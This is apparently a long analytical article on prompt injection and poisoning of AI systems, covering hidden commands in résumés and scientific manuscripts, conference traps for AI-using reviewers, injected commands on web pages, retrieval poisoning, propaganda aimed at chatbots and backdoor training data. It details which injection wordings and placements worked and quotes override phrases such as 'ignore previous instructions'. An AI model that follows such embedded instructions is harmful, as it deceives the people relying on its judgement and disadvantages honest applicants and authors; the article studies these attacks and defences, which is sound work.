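Honest applicants are still at a disadvantage when hidden text becomes common. As more applicants use it, each of them gains less, but those who don't use it lose more. The last honest applicant in the pool loses the most and so has the strongest reason to start using it. Once everyone does, the ranking is as fair as it was at the start, but only as long as everyone adds the same empty sentence.

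The average loss also doesn't show which applicants are harmed. Suppose an employer interviews the top three of ten applicants, and the one in seventh place uses a hidden command to move up to first. Everyone from first to sixth drops a place, but only the applicant in third loses an interview. The harm is therefore to honest applicants just above the cut-off, who have no way of finding out why they missed it.

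Real hiring is probably closer to the top of the table. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a pool of ten has about a one in ten chance of including at least one. An applicant who hides text will usually be the only one in the pool doing so, which is when it helps most.

A defence can also hurt honest applicants. Mu and colleagues told the models to reject any candidate trying to cheat. This lowered the attack success rate by 10.1 percentage points, but they report a 12.5% increase in false rejections. At hireEZ's rate of hidden text, an employer using this defence would turn away many honest applicants for every cheat it stopped.

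### Where self-promotion ends

Baxi and colleagues gave the models plain text, which doesn't show whether a recruiter could have seen the added sentence. A boast in black type at the top of the page would have had the same effect. Applicants have always described themselves as exceptional, and career advisers tell them to repeat the words of the job advertisement. Permitted help with writing a résumé can also sway a model. University of Maryland's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) reports that a screening model may favour résumés written by the same model, which would give an advantage to applicants who happen to use it.

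Employers tend to see hidden text as a matter of honesty. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* reports that Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job, where he thought integrity was critical. The head of another company, Zerolook, checked about a fifth of roughly 350 résumés for two engineering jobs and found one injection. The company rejected the applicant, who had relevant experience, and barred them from applying again, according to El Balad's *الـCV لم يعد مجرد خبرات.. متقدمون يخفون أوامر سرية لخداع أنظمة التوظيف*.

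Others blame the employers. The recruiter Deepali Vyas, quoted in Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026), argues that automated filters already reject good people whose careers don't fit the expected pattern. If a hiring process can't distinguish a great candidate from a well-prompted one, she writes, "the problem is not the candidates". An applicant who has the required skills but fears a filter will overlook them might hide a list of keywords without lying. The hireEZ researchers didn't check whether the hidden skills were real. Kingery adds that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

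Vyas is right about the process, but this doesn't excuse an applicant who hides a command, because the person who loses the interview is usually another applicant, who had no say in the employer's choice of software. The size of a sentence's effect on the ranking is also a poor guide to whether the sentence is fair, because an honest account of ten years' experience should have a large effect.

Concealment is a better test of manipulation. A recruiter can discount a visible boast or ask about a visible lie at interview, but can do neither with hidden text, which still affects the score. By this standard, a hidden list of true skills is also manipulation, though much milder than an invented job. An employer should find out how the text got there before rejecting anyone over it.

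Employers can remove much of the advantage that applicants gain from these tactics. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the extracted text with the visible page, which would catch most hidden text but not the visible boast that shifted DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking by four places. To counter such boasts, Baxi and colleagues suggest scoring structured evidence, such as dates and qualifications, instead of applicants' opinions of themselves, and having a person review the résumés near the cut-off.

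## Scientific papers that instruct their reviewers

Journals and conferences decide what to publish largely by peer review, in which other researchers judge whether a paper is sound, new and important. Like a job applicant, the author writes the whole document, but the model that reads it often doesn't belong to the journal or conference. Many venues ban or restrict AI in reviewing, so an author who puts instructions in a paper is most likely targeting a reviewer who uploads it to a chatbot without telling anyone.

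### Eighteen manuscripts

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server where scientists post papers, often before review. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the server for likely phrases and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the newspaper had found. The researchers had hidden the instructions in white or tiny type, as some job applicants do.

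All 18 manuscripts contained instruction injections. Ten had instructions only to write a positive review, three only to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three had an outline for the model to follow for the whole review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

Many of the instructions were almost identical, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from one another. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, traces the idea to a tweet from November 2024 and a paper by Ye and colleagues from the following month. Both were meant to expose the weakness. The three long outlines share the phrase "minor and easily fixable" with text that Ye and colleagues had tested, so a warning about the technique may have helped spread it.

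Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers or in published papers. He thinks 18 is an undercount, because authors could hide text in the version they send for review and remove it before posting the paper. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a later case that fits this suspicion. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research, found an instruction to give a "balanced but ultimately good review" in a preprint on SSRN, one of the four servers. It was in tiny type inside a figure, in exactly the colour of the graph. The journal version didn't contain it. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper after the authors confirmed that they had inserted the text.

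### Traps for lazy reviewers

One research team planned to withdraw its arXiv manuscript. Another author defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. On this view, the instruction affects only reviews that break the rules, so reviewers who read the paper themselves have no grounds for complaint.

Lin replies that an honest trap would not benefit the person who sets it. An author could have told the model to review a different paper, which would have exposed the reviewer without benefiting the author. The arXiv instructions all favoured the author. They were also poor traps, because a favourable review doesn't reveal whether a model wrote it. And they unfairly disadvantaged other authors whose papers compete for the same places.

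Lin calls the hidden text a questionable research practice, which is less serious than misconduct, because some authors may have copied it without much thought. But the 2026 policy of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, classes hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

### Four experiments

None of this shows that the instructions worked. Four studies tested hidden instructions on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, mostly ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects.

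In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers as first submitted. He converted each paper to text and made three versions. One began with a short instruction asking for high scores, one began with a short instruction asking for low scores, and one had no instruction. He counted a paper as accepted if the model rated it "borderline accept" or better.

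In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) imitated a reviewer using a chatbot. They uploaded 26 rejected papers to ChatGPT by hand, with four review prompts obtained from researchers, and repeated each combination ten times. Their main tests used GPT-4o.

*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 strategies on 13 models. Some strategies disguised the request with misspellings or odd symbols, some presented the review as a different task, such as testing software, and others invented support for the paper, for example from an expert. The researchers hid the text in the bottom corner of the last page. Eight open models reviewed 200 documents and five commercial ones reviewed 50. Some of these documents were blank conference templates, which no competent reviewer would accept.

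In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 trials on ChatGPT and Gemini. They chose papers from before November 2022, when capable chatbots were not yet widely available.

| Study | Models | Result without hidden text | Result with hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | Ten, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% to 99% of papers accepted, depending on the model | Up to 100% accepted |
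| Collu and colleagues | GPT-4o, with smaller tests on three others | Average rating of 7.9 out of 10 | 9.0 and 9.8 with the researchers' own two instructions |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Eight open and five commercial | Each document's score before the attack | Acceptance up to 86 points higher in open models and 13 in commercial ones |
| Torrielli and colleagues | ChatGPT and Gemini | – | Instructions followed in 78% of cases by ChatGPT and 86% by Gemini |

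The last column mixes three measures. A model that would have praised a paper anyway can follow an instruction to praise it without changing its verdict. A rating can rise by two points without turning a rejection into an acceptance.

Collu and colleagues also tested five of the instructions from arXiv on two papers and found no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings. In a preliminary trial of one of these instructions, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The model still listed weaknesses despite an instruction not to. It had received the hidden text, since its output confirmed this when the researchers asked about hidden instructions. The researchers suggest that the instructions failed partly because they contradicted the reviewer's own request. Hidden text also made no difference when Lin explicitly asked for critical comments.

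The researchers' stronger instructions were worded like the reviewer's own preference and began with the kind of tag that marks a user's message. On two papers, a different instruction, which told GPT-4o to use certain Cyrillic letters in its reply, worked in at least 90% of trials with the tag but in at most 5% without it.

### A reviewer that accepts nearly everything

Keuper's headline result is that simple instructions achieved acceptance rates of up to 100%. The baseline changes how impressive this is.

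| Model | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, asked for high scores | Accepted, asked for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
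| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Suppose 100 authors each add the flattering instruction to a paper. Mistral Medium and GPT-5 Mini would both accept all 100 papers, so a study that counts every acceptance as a success would report a rate of 100% for each model. But without the instruction, Mistral Medium would have accepted 99 of the papers and GPT-5 Mini 54, so the instruction changed one verdict by Mistral Medium and 46 by GPT-5 Mini.

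Subtracting the baseline can mislead in the other direction. Mistral Medium's acceptance rate started at 99%, so it could rise by only one point, which makes the model look almost immune. An instruction to give low scores cut the rate to zero, which shows how easily the model's verdict changes. A test that only tries to raise scores can't detect this weakness in a model that already accepts almost every paper.

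Keuper writes in his abstract that the acceptance rate without manipulation is above 95% "in many models", but his figures show this for only two of the ten, with two more at 94%. The bias is still large. Human reviewers gave a favourable rating in 43% of their first reviews of the same papers, and Keuper had told the models that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter. A model that accepts 94% of papers is of little use for choosing that quarter, even without manipulation.

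The three models at the bottom of the table may seem strict and hard to influence only because they misused the conference's rating scale. Between 56% and 70% of their ratings were values that don't exist on the scale, most often a 4, and a model that keeps giving a 4 whatever it reads will appear to resist manipulation.

More than one study has found this generosity. Human reviewers had rejected all 26 of the papers that GPT-4o rated 7.9 on average. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also used rejected papers and found that their scores were above the threshold for borderline acceptance before any manipulation. It suggests that the scores may be deserved, because authors often improve a paper after receiving reviews, so the version on arXiv may be better than the one the conference rejected. This can't explain Keuper's result, because he used the original submissions.

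The attack is harmful even when the baseline is high, because conferences also compare papers with one another. If every honest paper gets about 8 and a manipulated one gets 9.8, the manipulated paper ranks first even if no verdict changes.

### The same model with opposite results

GPT-5 Mini accepted every paper when Keuper asked it to, but none of the 15 strategies that Sahoo and colleagues tried raised its acceptance rate or GPT-5's. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose by at most 2 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by at most 13, or about six documents.

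The position of the text may account for some of this. Keuper put his instruction before the paper, while Sahoo and colleagues put theirs at the end, and Torrielli and colleagues found that instructions near the start consistently had more influence. Sahoo and colleagues also required the model to give a score and a reason for each of seven criteria, and the total score determined the verdict. One of their strategies raised GPT-5 Mini's total by an average of 1.84 points out of 35, which was not enough to change any verdict. The amount of reasoning could matter too, since GPT-5 Mini was far easier to manipulate in Mu and colleagues' résumé experiments when it was set to reason as little as possible. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

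Elaborate strategies were not always better. Disguising the request raised acceptance by 86 percentage points with Mistral Small, but claiming that the paper had widespread support lowered it by 20 points with Falcon 3, another open model. With GPT-5, the same claim lowered a paper's score by about one point out of 35. An author who tries to deceive an unknown model therefore risks a worse review, even if nobody finds the hidden text.

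The software that prepares a file for the model can also affect whether hidden instructions work. Keuper found that ChatGPT read white and tiny text in a PDF but that Gemini's chatbot did not, apparently because it worked from an image of the page. But Collu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could read their hidden text, and Torrielli and colleagues found that Gemini followed their hidden instructions more often than ChatGPT did. The products may have handled files differently at different times, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on either to remove hidden text.

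### Judgements that nobody can check

Peer review is a good test of Thornton's suggestion that models resist false comments because they can check the code, and that more subjective judgements are easier to sway.

A reviewer can't confirm that a paper deserves a 6 rather than an 8 the way a programmer can confirm a flaw from the code. The reviewer has to weigh a new idea against thin experiments, and competent people disagree about the result. As with summaries of security logs, planted text can change how a model weighs strengths and weaknesses without making it say anything false.

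Some of Keuper's results fit this explanation. The instructions that moved ratings from one extreme to the other had little effect on the models' summaries, which anyone can check against the papers. However, the instructions targeted the scores and arguments, not the summaries, which may be why the summaries changed little.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) provides better evidence that a paper can change a model's judgement. The attack rewrites only the abstract. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale and GPT 5.4 Mini's by 0.88. The best version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the first AI review had recommended rejection. Scores for soundness also rose, although the experiments and proofs were the same. Because the rewritten abstract contains no commands or hidden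 text, the model's judgement itself must have changed.

Other evidence suggests that models aren't always easier to manipulate on subjective tasks than on checkable ones. GPT-5's ratings hardly changed in the tests by Sahoo and colleagues, although rating a paper is as subjective as any task in this area. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's adaptive comments usually fooled models looking for flaws in code, a checkable task, by referring to things the models couldn't see. A checkable answer protects a model only if the model has the evidence it needs and relies on that evidence.

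The explanation also fits data injection better than commands. When one sentence cuts Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 94% to zero, the model is probably following the sentence rather than reassessing the science. It might just as readily follow an instruction to report a false sample size. This could be tested directly by hiding the same text in the same papers and asking the model for both a rating and some facts with known answers. Models can handle such questions. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 checked papers against a checklist with 86% accuracy but struggled with finer comparisons.

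### Instructions from the organisers

Conference organisers have used the same weakness to catch reviewers. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had two policies for its 2026 reviews. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors could require Policy A for their papers.

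*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and added hidden text to the PDF telling any model to include both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time.

The organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that broke Policy A. They came from 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use a model. The organisers deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used models for more than half of their reviews. The 506 reviewers included 398 reciprocal reviewers, who reviewed in return for having a paper considered. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions.

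A penalty this severe requires very few false accusations, and random choice is what keeps them rare. Suppose that a person writing without AI happens to use ten of the dictionary's phrases. The chance that these include both of the phrases picked for that paper is:

(10 ÷ 170,000) × (9 ÷ 169,999) ≈ 3 in a billion

The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, so there were roughly 80,000. If all of them had followed Policy A, the chance of even one false match would have been about 1 in 4,000. Agarwal and colleagues put the risk for the reviews that did follow Policy A at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it. The organisers avoided general AI-text detectors, which *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* describes as unreliable when false alarms are kept to an acceptable rate.

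The 1% includes only the cases this method detected, so it doesn't estimate how many reviewers used AI. The method was public for most of the review period, and it mainly catches people who upload a PDF and paste the answer into the form. It would miss a reviewer who rewrote the answer or whose model ignored the text. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they make no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

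These instructions meet Lin's standard for an honest trap, because they expose the use of a model without helping any author. He had proposed that journals use similar hidden text, which would tell the model to include unusual characters that an editor can search for.

### Objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers, and some reviewers objected publicly. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who said that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He noticed the hidden text because he converts PDFs to Word documents when reviewing. He rejected the first paper in which he found it because he thought its authors had written it, then withdrew the rejection when he found hidden text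 in a second paper. He fears that other reviewers made the same mistake and never corrected it.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review.

The organising committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the instructions in detail without making them less effective. It said it was telling reviewers who wrote in about the text not to penalise the papers. This helps only if reviewers write before rejecting a paper. The article gives no number of reviews caught at NeurIPS. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared its method with NeurIPS, defends the approach as feasible and says researchers expressed "overwhelming support" for it.

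Auer's objection about trust is a matter of values, but his mistake also shows a practical problem. A reviewer who finds hidden text can't tell whether the author or the organiser put it there, so the conference's trap makes honest authors look like cheats. A person might also well write the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper". If many papers shared the same common phrases, the calculation behind ICML's low error rate wouldn't apply.

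### Chatbots in actual use

The 795 reviews at ICML are rare evidence of hidden text working outside a laboratory. In early 2026, reviewers chose their own chatbots, wrote their own requests and presumably didn't want to be caught, but the chatbots still acted on the hidden text. How often a chatbot read the text and ignored it is unknown, so these cases don't give a success rate.

However, a model might include two harmless phrases, which don't conflict with writing a review, and still refuse to raise a score. The five arXiv instructions that failed against GPT-4o openly conflicted with the reviewer's request. The ICML result therefore shows that hidden text can reach and influence chatbots in ordinary use, but not how often it could reverse their verdicts.

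Reviewers could give the model images of the pages instead of the underlying text, which removed the hidden instructions in Keuper's test. Developers can also train models to resist hidden instructions. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write such instructions and another to give the same review with and without them. They report more resistance than with fixed defences. Neither approach deals with the rewritten abstracts, which are visible and look like ordinary editing.

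AAAI, a general AI conference, uses a model to review papers but not to score them. Lin describes how, starting with its 2026 meeting, every paper receives an AI review alongside the human ones, covering its content, technical details and related literature. Authors can still try to influence the AI review, but it has no score to inflate, and the human reviewers can compare any praise with the paper.

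## Web pages planted to be retrieved or used in training

An analyst who asks a model to summarise open sources about an event usually doesn't know which pages the model will read or who published them, because software chooses the pages and anyone can publish one. Conference organisers, by contrast, know who submitted a paper and which file the reviewer will read. Suppose a fuel depot burns down in a small town near a border, and an analyst asks an assistant who caused the fire. A government that wants its neighbour blamed can publish pages about the fire that the assistant may retrieve, even though it can't change the question or the model.

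### From question to answer

The assistant's software turns the question into search queries. A search engine finds matching pages and ranks them by relevance and usually by signs of reputation, such as links from other sites. The software inserts the text of the top few pages into the model's context window, and the model writes an answer from them, often with citations.

When an organisation searches its own document store, the software often converts the question and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then calculates how similar each document's embedding is to the question's and retrieves the documents with the highest scores. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted text must meet in such a system. The search must retrieve it, and the model must give the attacker's answer after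 reading it. Therefore:

chance of success = chance of retrieval × chance that the text sways the answer once retrieved

If a page about the depot has a 10% chance of reaching the model and sways half the answers when it does, it succeeds 5% of the time.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would score very high for similarity but would give the model no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore composed each text from two parts, one for each condition. The attacker chose a question and a false answer in advance, but could not see the documents in the store or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker also had no access to the search component. Even so, planting five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the false answer 97% of the time on one standard set of questions. The false answers were arbitrary, such as naming Tim Cook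 as the head of OpenAI, so a model would hardly ever have given them without the attack.

The size of the document store offers little protection because a planted text competes only with documents relevant to the same question. If the software retrieves five documents, five planted texts can fill all five places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports more success on several datasets than earlier attacks.

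Both studies assume that the attacker can get text into the store. On the open web, a page also has to outrank its competitors, which is easier when there are few of them, as in a search for a professor's name. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added a line to his own website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Microsoft's Copilot then included the claim in its description of him.

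### Commands on live web pages

Riedl's line was an instruction injection. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common these are on the public web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected commands, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the technique.

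The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts. Site operators wrote four-fifths of these injections, and commenters wrote under 2%. To study the techniques and aims more fully, they added 3,312 injections found through two search engines for internet-connected servers.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
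|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system, mostly by demanding meaningless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an automated visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Some injections appear in more than one row. Most of the commands seem to be aimed at programs that collect web pages in bulk, and many of their authors only want those programs to leave them alone. Promotional injections matter most to the analyst because some tell a model to treat the page as the authoritative source on a topic. Counting pages exaggerates how widespread this practice is, because 541 of the 542 injections that demand citation use the same template on a single host.

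About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Many were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as HTML comments and the headers sent with the page. They also tended to stay in place. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injected commands in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's full markup and 0.2% with the complete server response. Small models followed the commands most often, in 8.0% of plain-text runs. The commercial models followed them in 5 of 800 runs across all formats.

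Markup can show the model that somebody has hidden a passage, whereas plain text mixes the passage with the rest of the page. But the rates for the longer formats are low partly because the input was too long for some of the models. This caused errors in about a fifth of the runs with markup and a quarter of those with the full response.

The study probably gives a fair picture of crude commands, which are rare on the web and seldom work on strong models. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, so these commands may be becoming more common. In the study, 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task outright, partly because the researchers searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A false report about the depot contains no such phrase, so the search would miss it. The researchers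 therefore describe their count as a lower bound on explicit injections.

### A network with few readers

Pravda, a network of about 150 websites unrelated to the older publications of that name, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites the French agency Viginum, which traced the network to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its main English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month.

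The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, suggests that the articles may be meant for machines to read. Its researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming" and describe it as a way to get chatbots to reproduce propaganda (*Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). The articles' low readership fits this explanation, but it would also fit a campaign that had failed to find readers.

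NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request intended to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Ukraine's President Zelensky never banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots presented the ban as fact when NewsGuard asked why he had imposed it.

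Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article with a false claim. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 repeated one without such a link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, and the others may have drawn on Pravda without citing it. But Pravda mostly copies from Russian state media and other outlets, so the chatbots could have found the same claims in those sources.

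### The later study that found 5%

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots on 22 April 2025, a month and a half after NewsGuard published its audit. They asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

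They attribute most of the citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A search engine may find only propaganda on such a topic. Their results by type of question support this explanation.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
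| Detailed claims modelled on Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The average also hides large differences between the products. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda, Grok cited it 6 times, and Copilot accounted for the other 28 citations. Copilot cited Pravda in 35% of its 80 answers to the two narrower types of question. Gemini supported the most false claims, about 14 of the 21, although it never cited the network. Its errors must have had another source, such as other websites, its training or invention.

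### How the questions produce the gap

The two studies tested different chatbots, but their questions and scoring could account for most of the difference between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer, with an explanation and sources, on whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. NewsGuard asked why he had banned it, which encourages a model to supply reasons. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were also deliberate attempts to obtain misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards.

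NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for the three kinds of prompt, but an invented example shows how much they could matter. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of its answers to neutral questions, 30% to leading ones and 65% to malicious requests. A study with equal numbers of each would report:

(5 + 30 + 65) ÷ 3 ≈ 33%

A study that asked only neutral questions would report 5% for the same chatbot. Both figures would be correct, but 5% would be closer to what a careful analyst could expect.

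The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. They object that NewsGuard released neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme, which makes its figure hard to check.

NewsGuard's report may also have changed the results, because a claim that has recently appeared in a widely cited fact-check is no longer in a data void. In an informal test that an Australian university published in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers. One of these claims, that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, had misled four of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit, even though NewsGuard had worded that question neutrally.

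Both studies used only questions about false claims. A chatbot that answered "no" to all 13 questions would have had a perfect score, so the tests can't show whether greater scepticism also leads chatbots to reject true reports. Neither study included a comparison run with Pravda's pages removed from the search results, which is needed to measure the network's own effect.

Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to deliberate manipulation, but they acknowledge that a campaign could deliberately target a void. They doubt that Pravda does so, because it republishes everything whether or not other media cover the topic, and a campaign aimed at voids would be more selective. Their argument is reasonable, but Pravda's intentions matter little to the analyst in the fuel depot example. If the only pages about the fire come from one government's network, the assistant will probably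 retrieve them whether or not the network meant to fill the gap.

### Results from 2026

Newer tests also give very different rates. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 recent claims pushed by Russia, China or Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half were leading. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Some of this improvement may come from leaving out the malicious requests used in the earlier audit.

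Unlike the earlier audits, NPR's also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above the search results failed more often. An analyst who switched from chatbots to ordinary search wouldn't necessarily be better informed.

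The British think tank Demos took its questions from a single outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the European Union has sanctioned. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that Demos tested five models on 50 of the outlet's stories, in English, French and German. In 16.6% of answers, the models used the outlet's material in ways that could spread its propaganda, such as repeating it uncritically. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the information came from a sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or refuted the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the total as 3,000 answers. Some of the models were old by then, and OpenAI replied that the OpenAI model Demos had used was no longer in service and had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

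GDI, an organisation that studies disinformation, reported the highest rates in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), for which it chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

| Test | Questions about | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
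| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, a third of the prompts malicious | Claim repeated, even with a caveat | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, some widely debunked | Claim confirmed | 5% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent claims from three countries | No clear debunking | About 25% |
| Demos, published July 2026 | 50 stories from one outlet | Claim supported or amplified | 16.6% |
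| GDI, published October 2026 | Topics chosen as data voids | Contested or false claim repeated | 70% and 71% |

The rates don't form a trend, since each test used different questions and a different standard. But a recent model still gave poor answers where reliable coverage was missing, which supports the explanation that Alyukov and colleagues proposed. A working paper that NPR cites also supports it, finding that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That may be true for the public, but investigators often ask about obscure events.

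### The same pages as training data

A model trained on a planted page can repeat a claim from it without searching the web, so the analyst has no citation to check. Much of the text that developers use for training comes from Common Crawl, the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched.

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reported in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that it had found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, along with material from the Russian broadcaster RT and a Chinese operation called Glassbridge. The group could sometimes prompt a major open model to reproduce such content almost word for word. This is good evidence that the model learned from the material, but it doesn't show that the material changes answers to ordinary questions, because a model can memorize a false article and also learn that it is false.

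In the 2025 paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested what planted training data can do. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the input. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need more documents for larger models.

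In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a small share of the text in a widely used training dataset with medical misinformation and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000, made the models more likely to give harmful medical answers. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital could not have detected the poisoning by comparing those scores.

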